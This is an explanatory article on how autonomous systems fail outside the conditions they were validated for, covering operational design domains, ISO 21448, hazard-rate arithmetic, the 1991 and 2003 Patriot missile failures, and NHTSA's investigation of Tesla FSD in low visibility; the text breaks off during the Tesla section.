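# How autonomous systems fail outside the conditions they were validated for

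## Operating envelopes, unknown conditions and time to failure

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, missile batteries in automatic mode, drones that steer themselves, programs that play Go and software agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. Before putting such a system to work, its maker validates it, which means gathering evidence from test drives, simulations or trial matches that it performs acceptably. The evidence always comes from a limited range of conditions, and sooner or later the system meets others, such as a flooded street or an opponent with an unfamiliar style. Known failures of this kind run from an American Patriot missile battery in 1991 to robotaxi recalls in November 2026, and in several of them no component broke.

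The terms for describing such failures come partly from reliability engineering, which studies how long things last, and partly from regulations that require companies to write down the limits of their automated cars.

### What a maker declares, what it has tested and what the system meets

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a maker declares that its system is designed to work. ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), defines it as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". According to a note to the definition, "designed" here means "specified". A maker could therefore include all rain in an ODD without having shown that the system works in all rain.

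The validated envelope is the range of conditions for which a maker has evidence, and it can be much narrower than the declared domain. *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment* (Gorman and Payne, 2019) describes how engineers traditionally handled the difference. They stated a system's reliability for a range of operating conditions, tested it at the edges of that range, and delivered it with warnings about going further. Users were responsible for staying within the range. An autonomous ship on a long voyage, the paper's example, may have no user on hand to do this.

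An envelope exit occurs when the conditions a system meets in operation leave its validated envelope, whether or not the exit is detected. This can happen while the system is still inside its declared domain. A runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the system is within its limits, will not detect this kind of exit if it checks only the declared limits.

Neither boundary is sharp. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) treats ODDs as necessarily approximations of real conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating domain, and a model can learn from examples instead. A system's written limits are therefore likely to be vaguest where it depends most on learning.

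Measured limits can also vary between situations. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports how much sensor noise a driving model tolerates in each of six scenarios. A single noise limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four of them, so a maker who quotes one figure for "sensor noise" oversimplifies the operating envelope.

### Waymo's declared domain in California

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has filed such a declaration with California. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* sets out the domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on November 21, 2025. It covers two vehicles, the Jaguar I-PACE and the newer Ojai. The California Public Utilities Commission then had to accept the company's plan for passenger safety in the enlarged domain, and did so on August 14, 2026, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

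A footnote in the statement quotes the California Code of Regulations, which then defined an ODD as the specific domain or domains "in which an automated function or system is designed to properly operate". The definition also lists geographic area, roadway type, speed range, environmental conditions and other constraints, and Waymo's clauses follow that list closely.

The company's clauses on roads, speed and time of day set no limit that a car could cross. They cover freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, "other roadways", parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and at every hour of day and night.

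Only the weather clause contains an exclusion. The domain includes "all rain, fog, and other conditions", but Waymo does not currently allow driverless operation when snow or ice accumulation on the roadway is widespread. Waymo says its cars tend to drive more slowly as fog thickens or rain gets heavier. The clause sets no numerical limits for rainfall rate, visibility or depth of standing water, or for when patches of ice count as widespread. Waymo's recalls over flooded roads and over closed freeway lanes both concern conditions that this wording does not exclude.

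A map marks where the cars may operate, and it is the only part of the description that changed between the approvals of March and November 2025. Geographic limits are also far easier to enforce than weather limits. A car that has located itself can check its position against the map, but it has to detect ice before it can determine whether the ice is "widespread".

Waymo reserves the right, under the heading of dynamic operating parameters, to change the limits for some or all of its cars, for example by restricting service at certain hours, around certain road features or in certain weather. This is sensible, because an operator should be able to pull cars in before a storm. It also means that the public statement gives only the outer boundary, and the limits in force on a particular evening may be narrower and known only to the company. If a car meets conditions outside the limits in force,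 it is designed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop, that reduces the danger. The system also alerts the trained driver if one is aboard.

Waymo writes that its technology has proved highly transferable to new environments, but that it still completes a thorough validation process before driverless service begins in any new area. The statement describes the declared domain in some detail, but it covers the validation process in one sentence and gives no results, so readers learn very little about the validated envelope.

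The California DMV has since rewritten its rules and adopted the new version on April 28, 2026 (Reuters, *California adopts new rules*, 2026). The definition of the ODD in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* now includes the required presence or absence of particular traffic or road characteristics. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves in areas outside the declared ODD. Manufacturers must also identify restricted conditions, such as snow, fog, black ice, wet surfaces and construction zones, and describe how the system reacts when it is outside the ODD. Makers of ordinary-sized cars must have driven at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended ODD, but the article does not specify how many miles would be enough.

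### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 26262, the car industry's older standard for parts that fail, covers faults such as a short circuit or a software error. It assumes that a function is safe as long as the electronics carry it out correctly. ISO 21448, published in full in June 2022, covers the hazards that remain when nothing is broken. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. A camera may be unable to detect what it needs to, or the specification may have a gap. ISO calls either shortcoming a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that brings it out a triggering condition. In its example, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and stops the car. The sign's appearance from that angle is the triggering condition, and the weak recognition software is the insufficiency.

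The standard sorts the scenarios a vehicle may encounter into four numbered areas. The table below follows *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), and its last column gives the standard's aims for each area.

| Area | Known to the maker? | Hazardous? | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No reduction needed |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Assess the risk and change the system until it is acceptable |
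| 3 | No | Yes | Bring the probability down to an acceptable level through testing |
| 4 | No | No | No reduction needed |

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a scenario that can move between areas. A truck is carrying plates of ice on its roof. The automated car behind can only partly observe the load, so it keeps its usual distance, and its specified evasive manoeuvre is inadequate if a plate falls. The scenario is in area 3 until somebody on the design team thinks of ice plates, which moves it to area 2. It moves to area 1 when the engineers have made the car handle it acceptably. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that speeds up the move from area 3 to area 2 by generating layouts in a simulator and flagging those in which the navigation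 software violates a safety boundary.

The unknown conditions in the coming cases fall in Area 3, which nobody can simply list, partly because any hazard on a list is already known. There are also too many combinations to write out. Ten factors, such as rain, light and road type, with five levels each already give 5^10, or nearly ten million, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) assumes that no one can enumerate every conceivable driving situation. A fast enough simulator could work through ten million combinations, but searching those ten factors won't reveal an eleventh that nobody thought to include, which is the harder problem. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) notes that the SOTIF guidance offers a non-exhaustive list of factors to consider and no concrete method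 for finding new triggering conditions. It proposes that experts examine scenes and suggest triggers, which a statistical model then tests. This widens the search but still relies on experts recognising a trigger when they see one.

The sizes of the areas in the standard's diagram are also misleading. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) stresses that they represent the number of scenarios, not the risk. One common and deadly scenario can pose more risk than a thousand obscure ones. The standard also provides no metric for the size of the hazardous set, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023).

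Putze and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The classification depends on whether a scenario causes "hazardous behaviour", a phrase that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines. Attempts to reconstruct its meaning from the other definitions are circular, since those definitions already use it. Their modest remedy is to call behaviour hazardous if it can lead to a hazard, and to define a hazard as any potential source of harm. The criticism matters in practice because, under German rules, compliance with ISO 21448 suffices to show that a safety assessment meets the state of the art. I think the remedy works and keeps the four areas usable.

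Makers cannot list the unknown hazardous scenarios in area 3, so the standard has them estimate how common these scenarios are. Makers must evaluate known hazardous scenarios one by one, but for unknown ones they argue from statistics. If the system runs long enough in representative conditions and rarely misbehaves, the unlisted hazards are presumably rare too. California's new rules include a similar idea, and a safety case there may describe how testing covers "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios". The argument depends on knowing how often the system fails and on that rate staying constant.

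### Time to failure and the hazard rate

Let T be the time a system runs before it fails, counted from a stated starting point. Nobody knows T in advance, so reliability engineers describe it with a survival function, the probability that the system is still working at time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The function starts at 1 and can only fall. How fast it falls depends on the hazard rate h(t), which is the chance of failing in the next short interval, given no failure so far, divided by the length of the interval. If the interval has length d, a fraction h(t) × d of the systems still working will fail during it, which gives

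S(t + d) = S(t) × (1 − h(t) × d)

Subtract S(t) from both sides, divide by d and let d shrink towards zero. The result is that the slope of S at time t equals −h(t) × S(t). The solution that starts at 1 is

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

where H(t) is the hazard added up from 0 to t. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the sum is just λ × t, and

S(t) = exp(−λ × t)

If a system fails at a constant rate, on average once in 10,000 hours, its chance of running 1,000 hours without failure is exp(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. Its chance of running 10,000 hours is exp(−1), or about 37 per cent, so most such systems fail before reaching the average. Because the rate is constant, a system that has already run 5,000 hours is as likely to survive the next thousand as a new one.

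The SOTIF standard uses this assumption. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of an automatic emergency brake that sometimes stops the car for no reason. The benchmark is the average distance human drivers cover between rear-end collisions, found by dividing the total distance driven in a year by the number of such collisions. The test then counts unwarranted stops and treats them as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate, here per kilometre instead of per hour.

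Real hazard rates may not be constant. Some rise with running time alone, for instance when a small numerical error grows every hour. In those cases the time since start-up matters, and a restart resets it to zero. Other hazard rates jump when conditions change, and for those the time since the system left its operating envelope is more informative.

Suppose a vehicle fails once in 100,000 hours inside its validated envelope and once in 10 hours outside it, and spends one hour in 10,000 outside. (The figures are invented for the arithmetic.) Writing q for the share of time outside, the overall rate is

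λ = (1 − q) × λ_in + q × λ_out

Both terms come to about 1 in 100,000, so the overall rate is about 2 failures per 100,000 hours, and half of all failures happen in the 0.01 per cent of operating time spent outside the envelope. A tester who logs 10,000 hours has about an 80 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If a wet season or a move to another city raises the share of time outside the envelope from 0.01 to 1 per cent, the vehicle will fail about once in 1,000 hours, fifty times as often as before, although the vehicle itself has not changed.

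The test record provides evidence about λ_in, the failure rate inside the validated conditions, but almost none about λ_out, the rate outside them, because the tester spent almost no time there. Some knowledge does carry over. The physics of braking on a wet road is well understood, so an engineer can extrapolate from a damp road with fair confidence. Engineers have no comparable law for predicting how a learned model will behave on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike its training data. Waymo's experience that its technology transfers well is relevant evidence, but it covers only the places Waymo has tried.

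The assumption that failures are independent can also be wrong. A storm can put every car in a city outside its operating envelope in the same hour, causing a cluster of failures that would be very unlikely under the Poisson model.

### The warning-time condition

A system can leave its operating envelope without causing harm. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats exits as inevitable for any vehicle in an open environment and bases its safety argument on what happens next. The system must correctly classify the current conditions, recognise that they are outside the envelope, and respond with a manoeuvre such as pulling over, and each of these steps takes time.

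The requirement fits in one line. Let D be the time from the exit until something or someone detects it, R the time from detection until the system is safe again, and H the time from the exit until harm occurs if the system simply carries on. Then the system needs

D + R < H

Gorman and Payne take a similar view, treating the time available for a critical activity as the constraint that decides whether a system's other resources are sufficient. When no human user is watching the system, all of D and R has to come from the system itself or from people at a distance.

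D can be infinite. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a state in which a vehicle keeps driving outside its ODD without detecting that it has left. If an error then occurs, it may be a matter of luck whether the vehicle can still bring itself to a safe stop. Near a boundary, the vehicle may cross back and forth many times without detecting it. Suppose, for example, that the limit is a communication delay of 250 milliseconds and the delay hovers around that value. Starting a fallback at every crossing would make the vehicle useless, but waiting to confirm each crossing adds to D.

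R can be the problem even when detection is instant. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in kilometres per hour, so 50 metres at 100 km/h. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer, considers an automated car that is keeping the correct distance for dry weather when rain begins. The distance is now too short, although the car has made no mistake. It can drop back, but that takes time, and the vehicle in front may brake hard in the meantime. The paper therefore derives thresholds for braking capacity and for the time needed to become safe again, which determine whether the car may continue or must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

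Rain also shortens the view. Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, calculate the speed at which a car can still stop within the range of its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The distance needed to stop short of a stationary object is

(v + ρa)² / (2μg) + vρ + ½ρ²a

where v is the speed, ρ the response time, a the greatest acceleration the car might still be making before it responds, μ the road's friction and g the acceleration of gravity. In their model friction drops from 0.61 towards 0.4 as the film of water deepens. At 90 km/h, with a response time of half a second and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared (again figures chosen for illustration), the car needs about 69 metres at the higher friction and 99 at the lower. If heavy rain has meanwhile cut the lidar's range to 70 metres,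 the car cannot stop in time for what it sees. It has to slow to about 74 km/h. This is the warning-time condition written in metres, with speed as the one term the car can control. Yu and colleagues also cap the speed at the point where tyres would start to float on the water, and they demonstrated the method in simulation.

### Three ways out of the envelope

In the cases that follow, systems leave their envelopes because their surroundings change, their sensors degrade or their opponents adapt. Surroundings change when, for example, a street floods or a road crew closes a lane that was open the day before. The sensors may still work perfectly, but there is no evidence that the system responds correctly to their data in the new conditions. Sometimes the maker could have listed the condition and did not.

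Glare, fog, dust and radio jamming degrade sensors without changing the road or the target. ISO 21448 allows for this by counting a system's own perception capabilities among the conditions of its ODD. Degraded sensors make the warning-time condition harder to meet. A camera with reduced visibility detects an obstacle later, which leaves less time before harm, and if the system relies on the same camera to reveal the degradation, it may also be slower to recognize the problem.

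An adapting opponent differs from a hazard like rain because it looks for weaknesses. A Go player who finds a position that a program misjudges will steer towards it in the next game, and an army that finds a drone's navigation vulnerable will attack it there. The opponent is in effect searching area 3. The hazard rate measured in testing then has little bearing, because it reflects how often the bad condition arose by chance, and after a first success the opponent will bring that condition about deliberately. ISO 21448 explicitly leaves cybersecurity threats to another standard. The categories can also overlap. For example, a soldier who jams a drone's satellite signal is an opponent who adapts by degrading a sensor.

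## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that the US Army uses to shoot down aircraft and missiles. A radar finds a target, a computer identifies it and predicts its path, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In the 1991 war against Iraq, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at a missile that then killed 28 soldiers. Time to failure usually has to be estimated statistically, but for this battery it can be calculated with simple arithmetic. In the 2003 war against Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft.

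### A system designed for short stays

The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, investigated the Dhahran failure. According to its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the designers expected the system to be used in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. They also expected crews to move it often to avoid detection, so it would run for only a few hours at each site.

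In the Gulf War the Army put its Patriot batteries in fixed positions and left them running. Their targets were Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew at about Mach 5. Upgrades in the late 1980s had given Patriot a limited ability to hit such missiles, but nobody had used it against Scuds before. Both the targets' speed and the long running times were therefore outside the conditions Patriot was originally designed for. Army engineers worked hard on the speed problem, changing the software six times during the conflict, but paid much less attention to the running times.

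### From a tenth of a second to 687 metres

The radar first searches with its whole beam. When it detects an object that moves like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be at the next look, and then processes only the echoes from a region around that point, called the range gate. The computer accepts the object as a Scud if it appears inside the gate, and otherwise drops it as a false detection. The prediction depends on velocity multiplied by time, so for a target flying at v metres per second, a timing error of e seconds moves the gate by v × e metres.

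Patriot's clock counts tenths of a second from start-up and stores the count as a whole number. To get seconds, the computer multiplies the count by 0.1. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form:

0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100…

The computer's registers, its small working memories, hold only 24 bits. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, showed that the error figures fit a tenth cut off after 23 binary places. This makes the stored value too small by one part in 2^20, or about one in a million:

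stored tenth = 0.1 × (1 − 2^-20)

error per tick = 0.1 × 2^-20 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, which gives

3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2^-20 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

A third of a second is a long time for a Scud. GAO calculated the effect for seven running times:

| Hours running | True time (s) | Computed time (s) | Error (s) | Shift of range gate (m) | Shift (%) |
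|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3,600 | 3,599.9966 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 28,800 | 28,799.9725 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 72,000 | 71,999.9313 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 48 | 172,800 | 172,799.8352 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120 |
| 72 | 259,200 | 259,199.7528 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180 |
| 100 | 360,000 | 359,999.6567 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

The percentages for 8 and 20 hours come from GAO, and the others are scaled in proportion. GAO's table misprints the computed time at 100 hours as 355,999.6667, which is inconsistent with the 0.3433-second error in the same table. The shifts in metres imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the Mach 5 in GAO's text. At Mach 5, the shift at 100 hours would be about 575 metres.

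Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent. A battery therefore lost its ability to track Scuds after about 20 hours of continuous running. After four hours of running, the same clock error would shift the gate by only about 9 metres for an aircraft at Mach 2.

Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. To predict a missile's next position, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, so the time since start-up should not affect the calculation. If the computer converts both clock readings using the same slightly low value for a tenth of a second, the two errors almost cancel. Over a one-second interval, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels 2 millimetres.

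Skeel later learned why the errors had stopped cancelling. While adapting the software to fast ballistic missiles, engineers had added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but they did not insert it in all of the about half a dozen places that needed it. The computer was then subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole error since start-up in the result. On this account, the old software had the same rounding error, which became dangerous only after the partial improvement. A 100-hour test of the original software would probably not have revealed a problem.

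### Two weeks of warning

The first warning came from Israel, whose commanders ran data recorders on their Patriots. US commanders had decided against recorders because they believed the devices could cause an unexpected shutdown. A shutdown would have reset the clock. On February 11, 1991, the Project Office received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift of the range gate after eight hours.

Army officials thought the Israeli case was atypical and assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. But they confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on February 16. They did not use the data to work out how long a battery could run before it stopped tracking, although a 20 per cent shift in 8 hours implies a 50 per cent shift in 20 hours.

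On February 21 the Project Office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and said that a correction was on its way. The message did not specify a number of hours. Officials told GAO that they had seen no need for more detail because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran, had been running for over 100 hours when a Scud approached on February 25, so it had last started up no later than the day of the message. By GAO's figures, it had been unable to track a Scud for the last 80 of those hours.

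*Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016) describes how a unit further forward tracked the Scud as it passed, so the operators at Dhahran were expecting it. Nothing appeared on their displays because the computer had discarded the missile as a false detection. The battery did not fire, and the Scud hit an Army barracks, killing 28 soldiers and injuring 98.

The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. The cassettes had left the United States on February 23 and arrived in Riyadh on February 24, according to Saǧlam, but without the highest delivery priority. The Army attributed the delay to the time needed to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. It did not dispute the cause of the failure, and officials generally agreed with GAO's account of the facts.

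With a correct clock, the battery would have had a chance to shoot, but it might still have missed. A second GAO report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence of a destroyed target in only about 9 per cent of cases and weaker evidence in another 16 per cent. The Army had collected too little data to establish a firm success rate.

### Restarting as a remedy for drift

Restarting a Patriot takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets its clock to zero. A crew that restarted every eight hours would have kept the shift at or below 20 per cent, and the system would have been offline for less than five minutes a day. Installing each new version of the software required a shutdown of at least one to two hours.

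Saǧlam proposes a forced restart after 15 hours, with a warning two hours ahead so that the operators could choose a quieter moment. The gate would then shift by at most about 37.5 per cent. Saǧlam concedes that this choice has no military basis and that the Army would first have to test how much harm smaller shifts do. The chance of tracking a target is highest when it sits in the centre of the gate, so it may fall well before the 20-hour limit.

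A restart works here because the error builds up only from start-up and is held only in memory. It works even if nobody has found the fault, but someone has to know roughly how fast the error grows to decide when to restart, and the message of February 21 did not give that rate. Patriot's clock already held the running time, so a simple runtime monitor could also have warned every crew after ten hours, at 360,000 ticks.

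### Friendly aircraft in 2003

By 2003 the Army had new interceptors and twelve more years of experience. In a briefing after the invasion of Iraq, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained since 1991 mainly on ballistic missiles, the threat they had faced that year. It said some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

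The system did well against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. Patriots engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. But they also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. In a third incident, a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

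The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time, when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's accident summary, attributes this to very broad classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than only Iraq's. The aircraft also did not answer the battery's electronic identification request, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had little information about the wider airspace.

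The crew had about one minute to decide, and a person decided to fire. But the Army trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

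After this loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how this precaution contributed to the next loss. By his account, on April 2 the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track he attributes to electromagnetic interference. A battalion officer ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor probably found the F/A-18 with its own seeker. According to Central Command's summary, in a press report held by the AI Incident Database, the battery instead mistook the jet itself for a missile. Either way, the officer did not know or did not remember what the order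 would do in automatic mode.

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything it detected would have been hostile. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft of all kinds, and its first users had instructions not to use the automatic mode. The Scud attacks of 1991 changed that, because people are too slow to handle a ballistic missile engagement by hand.

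The Defense Science Board reached a similar diagnosis. Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war in 2003 it engaged only nine missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* reports that Army investigators considered this share unacceptable, although it amounted to only one wrongful shooting per 20,500 flights. With the same accuracy per flight, battles with nine missiles and only 41 friendly flights would produce about one wrongful shooting per 500 battles.

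### Drift and a changed mix of targets

The battery at Dhahran left its validated conditions gradually, as its timing error grew by 2.5 per cent of the range gate per hour, and a restart would have corrected it. Restarting the battery in Kuwait a minute before the Tornado appeared would have made no difference, because its classification rules were the same at every hour. The air traffic overhead had changed, and no clock or self-test inside a battery measures that. Coalition planners, however, knew roughly how many aircraft they would be flying and could have compared that number with the number of missiles they expected.

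The conditions of 2003 were known beforehand. The identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust repair. Patriots had also repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and Hawley had described the dangers of relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. By contrast, the 1991 clock error was unknown until two weeks before it caused any deaths.

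The Board recommended repairing the identification system, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control over engagements. More control can weaken missile defence, however. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to obtain permission. The order effectively put Patriot out of action, and by luck no more missiles came.

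The Army has since added oversight to the chain of decisions and taught crews to question what the computer reports. Hawley credits these changes but considers the training still too short. As of 2017, similar incidents were still happening in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

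## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes a car, but like Patriot's automatic mode, it depends on a person to watch for mistakes and take over when necessary. That person is an ordinary customer in the driver's seat, who has far less time to react than the minute that the Patriot crew in Kuwait had. Since October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust degraded the cameras while FSD was driving. Tesla designed the software to detect such conditions and alert the driver, but in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it did so too late or not at all.

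### The move to cameras alone

Until 2021 Tesla combined cameras with radar, which detects objects by their radio reflections and works in fog and darkness. In mid-2021 the company began relying on cameras alone, which it calls Tesla Vision. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, it also switched off the radar in older cars.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a "degradation detection" system that Tesla developed as part of the change and sent to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is a runtime monitor meant to recognise when the camera images have become too poor to drive by and warn the driver, who is the fallback.

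Removing a sensor reduces the value of tests done with it. After Tesla switched to camera-only cars, Teslarati, a news site that covers the company, reported that NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety still had to retest features such as automatic emergency braking on them. Tesla expected to regain its ratings within weeks. It is not publicly known whether Tesla also tested the camera-only cars in fog or glare. In July 2026, five years after the switch, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter titled *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asking for any validation work in reduced visibility from before or after the change.

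The declared domain is also hard to determine. In its letter, NHTSA quotes 15 public statements, including Tesla's "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and chief executive Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a post with a video that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA asked whether each statement was accurate and whether it implied more capability than the system has.

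### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on October 17, 2024, based on four crash reports. In one crash, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, according to the opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that this car was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, still with one death. In 2024 NHTSA had suspected that the system failed to react properly to poor visibility, but in 2026 it suspected that the system failed to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver.

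In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The pedestrian died on November 28, 2023. Tesla submitted its report of the crash seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a modest result, since affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and the other six would apparently have happened anyway. NHTSA's concern therefore extends to the updated software, although in March the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars.

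The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Separately, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. As of March 2026, investigators were also examining six more recent incidents.

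These cases show that the monitor can fail, but not how often. NHTSA collected them because they ended in crashes, and when the car warns its driver in time, there is no crash to report. To estimate a failure rate, the agency would also need the distance driven in poor visibility. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by weather.

### Why the monitor can miss what the cameras miss

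The degradation detector uses images from the same cameras it is meant to check. NHTSA asked for the size of the detector's training sets, how many examples of fog, glare and dust they contain, and the threshold at which it triggers. These questions imply that the detector is a learned classifier, which scores each image for signs of poor visibility and raises an alarm when the score passes the threshold.

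Fog shows the difficulty most clearly. It scatters light, so the contrast between an object and its background shrinks with distance. In the standard formula, if V is the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast is left, then at distance d the remaining share is

0.05^(d/V)

When visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps about 22 per cent of its contrast, and a car 150 metres away keeps about 1 per cent. Beyond some distance, an image of a road with a car on it is practically identical to one of an empty road. The detector reports no vehicle in both cases, and a monitor that receives the same pixels cannot tell which report is wrong. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as lane markings that fade out too early, and there may be few of them on a dusty open road.

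Glare can also defeat a monitor by spoiling only the part of the image that matters. A car 1.8 metres wide and 100 metres ahead spans about one degree, or 2 per cent of the width of an image that covers 50 degrees. A patch of glare around a low sun can therefore hide the car completely while the rest of the image stays sharp, and a quality score for the whole image could still be high. Aircraft that land by camera also face the problem of a monitor that shares its sensor with the system it checks.

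Tesla could lower the threshold so that the alarm sounds at the first hint of haze, but this would cause more false alarms, and drivers who hear many of them learn to ignore them. If the car also slows down at each alarm, it may surprise the traffic behind. On July 2, 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year-old evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

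Its information request has the same date. One of the 24 questions is about every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false braking and slowdowns in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the software to miss more real hazards. If they did, the changes may have made the ride smoother but the warnings later.

### Seconds of warning at 70 miles per hour

The July letter divides the handover into intervals and asks Tesla to supply each one for each kind of poor visibility:

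- from the moment an obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or to disengage
- from first detection until the driver receives an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

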